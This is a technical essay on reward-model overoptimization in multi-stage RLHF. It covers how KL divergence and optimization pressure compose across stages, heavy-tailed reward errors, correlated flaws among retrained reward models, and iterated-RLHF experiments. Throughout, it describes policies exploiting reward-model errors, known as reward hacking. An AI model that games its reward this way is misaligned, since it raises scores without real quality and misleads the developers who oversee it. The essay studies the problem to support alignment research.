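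With a fixed reference, only the last stage's rewards affect that stage's optimum. The safety reward therefore enters the exponent only once, but on prompts that the stages share, the optimum also loses the effects of earlier capability rewards. This gives developers a good reason to move the reference between stages, which has the side effect of putting more pressure on the safety reward model.

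### How distances combine in a Gaussian example

In a simple example, a policy's output is a single number, such as the degree of caution in an answer, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1. Two such distributions whose means differ by m have a KL divergence of m²/2. If the reward r rises linearly with slope g, training a stage to convergence multiplies the distribution by exp(r/β), which shifts its mean by a fixed amount, g/β, and leaves the variance unchanged.

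If each stage shifts the mean by 1, the KL of each stage is 0.5 nats. Ten shifts in the same direction move the mean by 10, which gives an endpoint KL of 50 nats. In general, the endpoint KL after k equal shifts in one direction is k² times the KL of a single stage.

If the output has many independent dimensions and each stage pushes along a different one, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared length of the total shift as the sum of the squared lengths of the individual shifts. The KL therefore grows only in proportion to the number of stages, k, and ten stages give 5 nats.

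| Ten stages of 0.5 nats | Endpoint KL | Endpoint distance | Summed stage distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Unrelated directions | 5 | 2.2 | 7.1 |

A frozen reward model with a fixed slope always pushes the policy in the same direction, so the first row applies and distances add exactly, as Gao and colleagues assumed for repeated rounds. The k² rule also matches the roughly quadratic KL growth they measured during unpenalised PPO.

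If the variance can change too, the sums become less reliable. In *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived the largest possible endpoint KL for two steps between any normal distributions. When the steps have small KLs ε₁ and ε₂, the maximum is about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂), or (√ε₁ + √ε₂)². For such steps, the sum of the stage distances, measured as √KL, is approximately an upper limit on the endpoint distance.

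For larger steps, the total can exceed what adding the distances gives. The exact formula gives a maximum of about 8.1 nats for two steps of 1 nat each, whereas adding distances would give 4. In this worst case, the mean doesn't shift, but the variance along one dimension grows from about 0.22 to 1 and then to 4.5. Such widening may be uncommon, because training on a reward usually makes answers less varied, but adding the stage distances can still understate how far a model has moved.

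### Best-of-n applied twice

Repeated best-of-n gives a second exact example. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to imitate the output of best-of-n with only one sample per answer, so they could repeat the process from the improved policy. They observed that best-of-n from a policy that already produces best-of-n answers is the same as best-of-n² from the original. With n = 16, the second round picks the best of 16 answers that were each the best of 16, which makes it the best of 256.

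| | KL, in nats | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Each round of best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| Sum of the two rounds | 3.67 | 2.71 |
| Endpoint, best-of-256 | 4.55 | 2.13 |

These figures use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is accurate when answers rarely repeat. The logarithms add exactly, since ln 16 + ln 16 = ln 256, but the formula subtracts 15/16 for each round and 255/256 only once for the endpoint. The stage KLs therefore sum to 0.88 nats less than the KL between the start and the endpoint. This shortfall grows with more rounds. Ten rounds of best-of-2 have a KL of 0.19 nats each, or 1.9 in total, but they end at best-of-1,024, which is 5.9 nats from the start. Adding the stage distances instead of the KLs overstates the total distance.

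Over many rounds, the endpoint KL grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so the k² rule from the Gaussian example does not hold for every frozen reward model. How the KL grows depends on how the scores are distributed and how the method uses them.

#### When pressures multiply

Sessa and colleagues also showed that best-of-n is the exact optimum of a KL-penalised objective. Ignoring a correction for ties, the reward is the logarithm of an answer's quantile, meaning the share of the reference policy's answers that it matches or beats, and the penalty weight is 1/(n − 1). Pressure is the inverse of that weight, so best-of-16 has a pressure of 15. Two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to best-of-256, which has a pressure of 255, whereas adding the pressures of the two rounds gives only 30.

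The discrepancy arises because each round ranks answers against those of the current policy. An answer that beats a share q of the original policy's answers beats only q¹⁶ of the best-of-16 policy's answers. Its log-quantile under the best-of-16 policy is therefore 16 times as large, so the second round contributes 16 × 15 = 240 on the original scale. Adding the first round's 15 gives 255.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, can also change the reward scale during training. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides their rewards by the spread of rewards within the group. As the policy's answers become more alike, that spread can shrink, so a given difference in raw score counts for more. Adding up 1/β could then understate the pressure on the reward model.

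The iterative version of BOND avoids the need to choose one large n, partly because too large an n causes overoptimization. It uses a small n, such as 2, and moves the reference as training proceeds. But M rounds of best-of-2 amount to best-of-2^M, so the number of rounds determines the effective n, and a developer still has to decide when to stop. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the repeated process reaches its limiting policy only after distillation to convergence. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that log-quantiles resist reward hacking better than raw scores, because they depend only on how answers rank and discourage bad answers most strongly. But using log-quantiles doesn't help when the reward model ranks an exploit first.

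### Why a limit on each stage does not limit the endpoint

A KL limit that is known to be safe for one run may not be safe when applied to each stage of a long pipeline. In the Gaussian example with shifts in one direction, ten stages at a limit of 1 nat end 100 nats from the start. To keep the endpoint within 10 nats, each stage would have to stay within 0.1 nats, which is a hundredth of the total limit rather than a tenth.

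Rare exploits can produce an even larger discrepancy. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million, and each stage multiplies its odds by 1,000. Its probability is about 0.1% after one stage and 50% after two.

| | KL, in nats | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 0.006 | 0.08 |
| Second stage | 2.8 | 1.66 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 1.74 |
| Endpoint | 6.2 | 2.49 |

In this example, two stages apply equal pressure using the same frozen reward model. The distance from the starting policy to the final one is greater than the sum of the distances covered in each stage. Almost any KL limit would permit the first stage.

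If the exploit's probability had started at one in a trillion and reached the same 0.1% after the first stage, the KL for that stage would still be only 0.02 nats, but the endpoint would be 13 nats from the starting policy. For distributions in general, limiting the KL of each stage does not guarantee any finite limit on the endpoint KL.

A developer can instead measure KL from the first policy, which requires keeping that policy and running it on the later stages' prompts. Total pressure offers another check if the reward model's scores span a known range R. The formula for π_k implies that k converged stages can raise an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(kR/β), so the endpoint KL is at most kR/β. This limit covers the whole pipeline, but it grows with every stage and may be very loose. In the last example it is 13.8 nats, more than twice the true value.

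### When reward errors have heavy tails

The examples so far have modest scores, so a large gain in proxy reward requires a noticeable KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a large gain can require almost no KL if the reward model occasionally gives extreme scores, so that its score distribution has a heavy tail. This means that the probability of a score above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws have heavy tails, but normal and exponential distributions don't.

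Their proof constructs a policy that leaves most answers alone and makes very high scores slightly more common. Choose a threshold t and raise the probability of a score above t to c/t. These answers then contribute at least c to the average score, because each is worth more than t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / P(score > t)).

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as the threshold rises.

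Suppose the original policy scores above t with probability 1/t³, which is a power law, and a new policy raises that probability to 1/t. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds about 1.5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the original policy. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.00003 nats. If the original probability is exp(−t) instead, a gain of about 1 requires roughly 1 nat at either threshold.

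Kwa and colleagues extended this construction to language models whose reward depends only on the finished answer. If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy and the gold reward has a light tail, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, but no higher gold reward than it does. This holds whether or not the reward model's errors are related to the true quality of the answers.

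"Catastrophic" here means that training doesn't improve gold reward. A policy with almost no KL has little room to get worse than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues expect gold reward to end up near its starting level under a larger KL limit too, but their argument is informal. They reason that a policy already rewarded for extreme exploits gains more by making them more extreme than by keeping its other answers good. Because it can't exceed the KL limit, it would let the quality of those answers fall in order to make the exploits more extreme.

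A heavy-tailed proxy reward undermines both hypotheses about stages, because Z is infinite at every positive pressure. Even a single stage with a strong penalty then has no optimum, and the objective can grow without limit. A developer can't make the pipeline safe by reducing the number of stages or the pressure in each. A bounded reward prevents this extreme failure, but pressure still accumulates over repeated stages.

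#### Light tails can also fail after several stages

Repeated stages lengthen even a light, exponential tail. Suppose the probability of a score above x is exp(−x), and each stage applies a pressure of 0.3. The first stage reweights the distribution by exp(0.3x), which changes the tail to exp(−0.7x). The next two stages change it to exp(−0.4x) and then exp(−0.1x). The KL divergence from the previous stage is 0.07, 0.19 and 1.61 nats in turn, and the average score rises from 1 to 10 over the three stages. A fourth stage has no optimum, because the total pressure of 1.2 exceeds the original tail's decay rate of 1.

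Normal distributions don't have this problem, because their tails fall off faster than any exponential and each stage only shifts them. An actual language model's answers have a maximum length, so their scores have a maximum too. If there is no optimum in theory, the model's policy would shift toward the highest scores available. Tests on the starting policy alone would not show that the fourth stage differs so much from the first.

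#### When errors are harmless

Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent, light-tailed error, and gold reward has no upper limit, optimization raises gold reward without limit as the penalty approaches zero. This happens because exp((gold + error)/β) splits into one factor for the gold reward and one for the error. Since the two are independent, the gold factor favours good answers exactly as it would without any error, as long as both factors have finite averages.

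Since k stages at β have the same optimum as one stage at β/k, this result also covers a frozen reward model used at more and more stages. Under its assumptions, repetition never causes overoptimization. The running-total hypothesis can therefore hold only if the reward model's errors are related to the quality of the answers or have heavy tails.

The assumption that a reward model's errors are independent of answer quality is hard to relax. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model whose errors average zero at every level of quality, but which is noisy for mediocre answers and exact for the rest. Under strong selection, nearly all the top scores go to mediocre answers that the model happens to overrate, so gold reward can't rise above the mediocre range.

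The heavy-tail result also holds without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues studied selecting answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. If the proxy's errors are independent of gold reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail than gold reward does, average gold reward returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. Repeated best-of-n would presumably move gold reward back toward that level too, since every round raises the effective threshold.

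#### The tails of two actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models meet the condition, using Starling 7B-alpha (7 billion parameters) and an OpenAssistant model (1.4 billion). They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, so their tails appeared light. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. But random tokens represent a language model's answers poorly, so the Llama texts are the more relevant test.

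Random samples reveal little about extremely rare answers, so the researchers also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The exploit in the theorem, by contrast, raises the average score a lot with little divergence.

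These results are encouraging but narrow. They cover two fairly small reward models, and the search reached only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The test also measured the tail of the score distribution rather than the error distribution, though a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error. In a pipeline with several stages, it would be worth repeating the test on the current policy's answers, since earlier stages may have made high-scoring answers much more common.

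If the tails are light, something else must explain the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent, so features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open ones too. Dependence seems the more natural explanation, since reward models commonly favour features such as length that become harmful in excess. It is also the condition under which damage accumulates when a frozen reward model is used repeatedly.

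### Where real training departs from the optimum

The composition result assumes that each stage converges and that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Actual stages usually stop before converging. With a moving reference, the nominal total pressure then tends to overstate how far the policy has tilted towards high scores, unless the algorithm rescales rewards during training. With a fixed reference, stages that stop early each cover part of the distance to the same optimum, so proxy reward keeps rising from one stage to the next. A developer could mistake this rise for pressure that accumulates without limit, but proxy reward would level off at the value a single converged stage would reach.

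Ackermann and colleagues tested the theorem by training on a summarization task. One run used β = 0.06 with a fixed reference, and the other used β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps. Under the theorem, the optimal policies should match after five resets. The two runs had fairly close proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a higher gold reward. Identical policies would have had identical gold rewards, so the runs can't both have reached the shared optimum. Similar proxy rewards are therefore weak evidence that two training routes produced the same model.

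The training algorithm can also change the policy in ways that the formula rules out. Reweighting by exp(r/β) never changes the relative odds of two answers with the same score. Rad and colleagues analysed a model of GRPO without a KL penalty, in which the correct way of solving a problem that was most common at the start gradually crowds out the others, even when all receive the same reward. Several such stages would reduce the variety of answers and add to the endpoint distance without exploiting the reward model any further.

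Finite sampling matters most for rare exploits. Training can reinforce only answers the policy produces, and an exploit with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear among 100,000 samples. A real first stage might therefore leave its probability unchanged, whereas the converged optimum would make it a thousand times more common. But if some other stage happens to raise the probability to one in a thousand, the exploit will appear about 100 times in 100,000 samples at the next stage that uses the frozen reward model, and training can begin to reinforce it.

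## What theory says when the reward model is retrained between stages

When developers retrain the reward model between stages, the same errors no longer affect the policy at every stage. Gao and colleagues estimated how much this helps by applying their single-run curve to each stage separately.

### The multi-round formula

Their reinforcement-learning curve gives the gain in gold reward as R = d(α − β ln d), where this β is a fitted coefficient and not the penalty weight. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round then adds

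(d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)).

Since ln(d/k) = ln d − ln k, the k rounds together give

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The last term, βd ln k, is the whole benefit of retraining. The derivation assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds, so each retrained model follows the original curve again, starting from the current policy. It also assumes that distances add across rounds.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, gold reward in a single run peaks at a distance of 10.3, up by 3.1, and is back to its starting level by 28.0. At d = 30, it is about 0.6 below that level. Five rounds of d = 6 cover the same total distance, but each adds about 2.8, for a total of 13.9. Part of this advantage arises because the single run went far past its peak, but stopping at the peak would still have gained only 3.1, less than a quarter of the five rounds' total. The absolute numbers aren't realistic, because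 Gao and colleagues scaled gold scores to a variance of 1, and 13.9 would be a gain of nearly 14 standard deviations.

The formula can also be written as R = d(α − β ln(d/k)), which is the per-stage hypothesis in exact form. Whether training helps or harms depends only on d/k, the distance covered in each round. In the example, for any number of rounds, the total gain is positive if this distance stays below 28.0, and no round passes its own peak if it stays below 10.3.

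Retraining doesn't change the αd term, so it doesn't reduce the share of the proxy gain that comes from selecting on noise. If proxy reward rises by 2 points per unit of distance and half of that is noise, then over a total distance of 30, 30 of the 60 points gained are noise, whether the developer covers that distance in one run or five. Retraining helps only with the β term, which Gao and colleagues link to errors on unfamiliar answers.

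### Where the assumptions are weakest

For a fixed total distance, the formula predicts that gold reward grows without limit as the number of rounds increases, because the curve's slope is infinite at the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, because they expect their curve to fail below some minimum distance, which they did not determine. The table compares the formula with the ln(1 + d) version, whose slope at the starting policy is finite. Both columns use α = 1, β = 0.3 and a total distance of 30.

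| Rounds | Distance per round | Gold reward, ln d | Gold reward, ln(1 + d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 13.9 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 20.1 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 61.6 | 29.7 |

The two versions roughly agree for five rounds but differ by a factor of two for 1,000. With a finite slope, the gain cannot exceed αd, which is 30 here. The case for a few substantial rounds therefore doesn't depend much on the exact curve, but the formula isn't useful for a pipeline that retrains its reward model after every small step.

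Constant coefficients imply that the tenth round can gain as much as the first, which is a strong assumption because gains presumably become harder to find as the answers improve. If α falls by 0.1 each round and the other numbers stay the same, five rounds of d = 6 gain 7.9 instead of 13.9. The distance at which gold reward peaks also falls, from 10.3 in the first round to 5.3 in the third, so d = 6 overshoots the peak by the third round, and a sixth round would lower gold reward. A per-stage limit can therefore become unsafe even though nothing carries over from earlier reward models. The coefficients could also improve if developers pool the judgements from all rounds, because later reward models would then have more data, which raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization in single runs.

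The assumption that distances add matters less. Gao and colleagues based it on single runs that used one frozen reward model, whereas retrained models may push the policy in different directions. If the directions were unrelated, as in the Gaussian example, five rounds of d = 6 would end only 13.4 from the first policy. Each round would still gain 2.8, because the gain depends on the distance covered in that round. The comparison with a single run would change, because a single run to 13.4 would gain 3.0, while one to 30, the sum of the five distances, would lose 0.6. Wolf and colleagues later relaxed these assumptions in experiments that retrained the reward model every round.

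### How errors accumulate over stages

The multi-round formula treats each retrained reward model as a fresh start. If it isn't, a simple model shows how the errors combine across stages. If the reference moves and each stage is trained to its optimum, the policy after k stages is the initial policy reweighted by exp((r₁ + … + r_k)/β), where rᵢ is the reward at stage i and β is again the penalty weight. If each reward is the true reward plus an error, the sum in the exponent is k times the true reward plus the sum of the errors.

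Suppose the errors across answers have a standard deviation of 1 in every stage, and the errors of any two stages have correlation ρ. Their sum over k stages has variance k + k(k − 1)ρ, from k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ. A frozen reward model has ρ = 1, so its accumulated error has a standard deviation of k, compared with √k when the errors are independent (ρ = 0).

| Stages | Frozen model | Correlation 0.5 | Independent errors |
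|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 6.7 | 3 |
| 100 | 100 | 71 | 10 |

These differences become much larger in the policy, because an answer's probability depends exponentially on its accumulated error. If two answers are equally good but one has an accumulated error one standard deviation above average after nine stages, while the other's is average, the first becomes more likely relative to the second. With β = 1, its relative odds are multiplied by about 20 if the stages' errors are independent, 820 if their correlation is 0.5, and 8,100 if the reward model is frozen.

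For large k, the accumulated error is close to k√ρ, so with any positive correlation it eventually grows in proportion to the number of stages, as it does with a frozen model. The true reward in the exponent also grows in proportion to k. Retraining therefore lowers the ratio of error to true reward, but never below √ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, that limit is about 0.71, compared with a ratio of 1 for a frozen model.

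A larger accumulated error doesn't always mean lower gold reward. Suppose true quality and error are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. Nine stages raise gold reward by 9 whether the reward model is frozen or retrained with independent errors at each stage, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' result that retraining doesn't help with ordinary noise. The summed stage distance is also 9 in both cases. But the frozen model moves the policy 81 nats from the start, while the retrained models move it only 45 because their errors point in different directions. As with a frozen model, the errors would have to be related to quality to do harm.

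The illustration also leaves out the main reason for retraining, which is to get new judgements on the answers that the last stage made more common, including any exploits. Errors on those answers may therefore be much less correlated between the old and new reward models than errors in general, and could even change sign if the new model overcorrects.

### Whether separately trained reward models share flaws

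The independence assumption requires a retrained reward model to make new mistakes. A weaker requirement is that reward models differing only in their random seeds make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the classic test of this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had nearly identical accuracy on held-out data.

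The models disagreed more once a policy had moved away from that data. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, but they also overrated each other's top choices. Averaging five models therefore helped more when they differed in pretraining. With the largest reward models, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with one reward model, 87.3% with five that differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% with five that differed in pretraining.

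However, some flaws appeared in every reward model in the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50% under three of the five reward models and under their average. Summaries doubled in length, and models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers. The researchers' explanation is that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad answers but can miss it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. The reward models can therefore all give high scores to the same exploit even when their scores differ on most answers.

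New judgements might fix the list problem, because the preferred and rejected answers in the original data contained lists about equally often. Once half the policy's answers are lists, new comparisons would show whether people like them. An ensemble trained on the old data lacks this information, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results are better evidence about retraining with a new seed than about retraining on new judgements.

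Newer results are mixed on whether reward models that differ only in their seed make independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter Qwen judges that differed only in the seed of their reinforcement learning. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), by contrast, ten reward models with the same data and foundation differed substantially in how they scored the same answers, with an average variance above 4. This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the preference data don't fix a reward model's zero point, so some of the variance could come from offsets that leave the ranking of answers unchanged.

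#### Flaws inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and retraining often starts again from the same one. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used the same base model in every round. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that some of a reward model's biases come from this base. They trained reward models based on Llama and Gemma with the same preference data and settings, then used them to score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love".

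With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stabilized without closing. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and that didn't close the gap between Qwen and either of them. The test covers very short answers and values on which people differ, so the leanings aren't necessarily errors. But it suggests that a small new dataset in each round would leave some inherited preferences in place. Pooling the data from all rounds is more promising, because the total can eventually reach the amount that reduced the gap.

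Switching to another company's base model may not help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on three language-inference tasks and a set of preference comparisons. On the main inference task, the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all made up of models from different families.

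The correlation was 0.44 on the preference comparisons, which are closest to what a reward model does. With that correlation, the error model above gives an accumulated error of 6.4 after nine stages, slightly closer to the 9 for a frozen reward model than to the 3 for reward models with independent errors. This is only a rough estimate, because Kohli prompted general-purpose models instead of training reward models, and the correlation covers all items, not just the errors a policy would exploit.

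Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied trained reward models and found that four of them were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge and proved that random noise in such a judge looks exactly like an error common to all the models. Their test with five models on school mathematics problems avoids this problem, because the answers can be checked. Averaging all five models, rather than using one, clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the selected answers, but raised the share of those answers that were correct by only about 3 percentage points.

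None of these studies retrained a reward model on answers from a policy trained with an earlier reward model. Their results give reason to doubt that successive reward models are fully independent, but the correlation between them in an actual pipeline could be lower than any the studies report.

### Errors in the human judgements

Retraining can bring a reward model closer to the judgements it learns from, but those judgements may themselves be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe such errors as a second source of overoptimization, which their experiments can't capture because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. They give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from the same camera angle would presumably have rewarded the same behaviour.

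Random labelling errors, such as slips of attention, largely average out over many judgements, but systematic errors recur in every round. For example, people without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether a chemistry answer is dangerous, and may trust it more if it opens with a warning. The first reward model learns to favour warnings, and the policy produces more of them. If people with the same gap in knowledge judge the next round, the retrained reward model learns the same preference, so it is no better than a frozen one for this error.

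In the error model, a systematic human error can be a small part of each stage's error and still dominate the total. If each stage's error has a variance of 1, a quarter of it from the human error and the rest independent between stages, then after nine stages the human part has a variance of 81 × 0.25 = 20.25 and the rest has 9 × 0.75 = 6.75. The human part is three quarters of the total after nine stages and 97% after 100. The running-total hypothesis thus applies to the errors that retraining repeats, even if the per-stage hypothesis applies to the others.

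People's errors seem less alike than language models' errors. On Kohli's three inference tasks, ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation between errors of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. That favours human judges over an AI judge as the source of new labels. But the comparison treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so a mistake most people make would have counted as a correct answer.

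Comparing successive reward models won't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab proved this for judges in general. If the old and new reward models both score one answer a point above another, the first answer may really be a point better, or the two may be equally good and both models may overrate the first by a point. The scores are the same in either case, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining two outside measures that work in different ways, which are less likely to share errors.

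## Experiments that retrain the reward model each round

Wolf and colleagues directly tested whether retraining the reward model gives each stage a fresh start. In each of four rounds, they collected judgements, trained a reward model and optimized a policy against it. Across experiments, they varied what each round inherited from earlier ones.

### The AlpacaFarm experiment

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of 52,000 instructions for simulating chatbot training. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a proxy with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, on these comparisons. They then used PPO to optimize the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps, and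 every 300 steps they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions. They ran every configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

The number of training steps limited the policy's movement much more than the KL penalty did. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.0001 in every round, so pressure, measured as 1/β, was always 10,000. At that weight, moving the policy 200 nats from the reference reduced its reward by only 0.02 points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if two answers differ by 0.02 points, people would prefer the higher-scoring one just 50.5% of the time.

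Wolf and colleagues varied three choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest round's comparisons; all rounds' comparisons pooled; a sample from every round, with the total held constant |
| Reward model | The latest model; the average score of all models so far; the lowest score from any of them; a single model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original fine-tuned policy; the previous round's final policy; a blend of policies |

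They made the blend by interpolating between the previous round's starting and final weights. A setting of 0.5 starts the new round halfway between them, and a setting of 1 continues from the final policy.

### Newer comparisons and more comparisons both helped

In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats (d ≈ 14) and became negative. When later rounds restarted from the original policy, gold reward stayed positive even at high KL, whichever preference data the researchers kept. Endpoint distance therefore can't determine the damage alone, because the same KL did much less harm with later reward models than with the first.

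Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats, and its advantage appeared as early as the second round. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model was trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data delays overoptimization. But the runs that kept only the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the first round's collapse, so new judgements must help even when the amount of data stays the same, probably because they cover the kinds of answers that the previous reward model had overrated. The evidence from these runs is a little thinner because they used only four seeds. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy would help show how much of pooling's advantage comes from quantity alone.

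Combining the reward models helped less than pooling their training data. With 70-million-parameter proxy reward models, averaging their scores or weights was not clearly better than using the latest model. With 160-million-parameter proxies, taking the average or the lowest score was, by the fourth round, nearly as good as pooling the data.

Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in the fourth round under every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In the runs with pooled data, the distributions became more alike early in each round, then diverged again at high KL, fastest in the first round. This comparison can reveal problems among the highest scores that an average would miss, but it doesn't measure whether the two reward models give high scores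 to the same answers. If a proxy ranked every answer in reverse, its distribution could still match the gold model's exactly.

### The policy that each round starts from

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust choice, but every round then has to repeat the optimization done in earlier rounds, which limits how far the policy can be optimized.

Starting each round from the previous round's final policy worked worst. Each new round began at a high KL from the original policy because the drift from earlier rounds had accumulated. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds and never recovered. In the third and fourth rounds, mean gold reward did not rise above zero.

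Starting from a blend gave results between these two. Average gold reward improved steadily from round to round but didn't catch up with the restarted runs. Results also differed between seeds, since blending couldn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized severely. Blending worked considerably better with the larger proxy. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a better reward model guides recovery and does less damage in the first place. They think blending might eventually match or overtake restarting with more rounds, but they did not test this.

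#### A matched comparison in the second round

The best restarted runs used pooled data, while the continued runs used samples of constant total size. Comparing them directly would mix the effect of the starting policy with the effect of having more data. Wolf and colleagues therefore also tested restarting with sampled data, and those runs improved every round.

The second round is the most informative because the two kinds of run differed mainly in their starting policy. Their first rounds were the same apart from chance, so their second reward models learned from the same kind of comparisons. The number of steps and the penalty weight were also the same. The continued runs overoptimized again, while the restarted runs improved.

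This counts against the per-stage hypothesis, which predicts that equal pressure does similar harm. It also shows that a refreshed reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that an earlier one damaged. Half of the second reward model's data came from the policy that the continued runs started the round with, so the reward model was trained on answers like theirs. Unfamiliar answers are therefore unlikely to explain those runs' poor results, at least at the start of the round.

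#### Constant coefficients and additive distances

The continued runs are the relevant test of the two assumptions behind Gao and colleagues' multi-round formula, because the restarted runs don't build on the policy's movement in earlier rounds.

The formula allows gold reward to fall over several rounds. With the earlier invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, a round that covers a distance of 30 loses 0.6, so four such rounds would lose 2.4. But the formula also predicts a steep gain at the start of every round, so gold reward would peak at 2.5 during the second round and still reach 1.3 during the fourth. In the continued runs, any such gain was too small to lift the mean gold reward above zero in the last two rounds, so constant coefficients look like a poor assumption for a policy that has already overoptimized.

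The coefficients also changed in the restarted runs, but in the opposite direction. The later curves were better than the first, presumably because the reward models had improved. A developer therefore can't measure the curve once and use it to set a limit for every later round.

The assumption about distance is harder to judge. Since KL compounded, later rounds didn't just reverse the movement of earlier ones. But in the Gaussian example, two rounds that each cover 200 nats could leave the policy 800 nats from the start if both move it in the same direction, or 400 if the directions are unrelated. Comparing the KL within each round with the KL from the original policy would distinguish these cases.

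#### Distance, damage and lost entropy

The continued runs entered the second round already damaged and far from the original policy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of distance and damage. A better test would stop the first round at its gold-reward peak and continue from there. If the second round still failed, distance would be the more likely cause. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for developers who don't restart from the original policy.

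They attribute part of the failure to lost entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become too uniform. If a policy gives the same bad answer to a prompt 99.9% of the time, a batch of 32 answers has only about a 3% chance of containing any other answer for training to reinforce, however good the reward model is.

Lost entropy supports part of the running-total hypothesis, because the effects of one stage carry over to the next. But this can happen even if the reward models share no flaws. It also suggests a remedy such as preserving variety during training, instead of limiting the total distance.

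Low entropy may also have made the comparison data less informative in the continued runs. In the second round, both kinds of run gathered comparisons from equally overoptimized policies, but after that only the continued runs gathered them from a policy that had never been reset. If that policy's two answers to a prompt were nearly identical, the gold model's preference between them would have added very little to the next reward model's training. This could have made recovery harder in the third and fourth rounds, even though the number of comparisons stayed the same.

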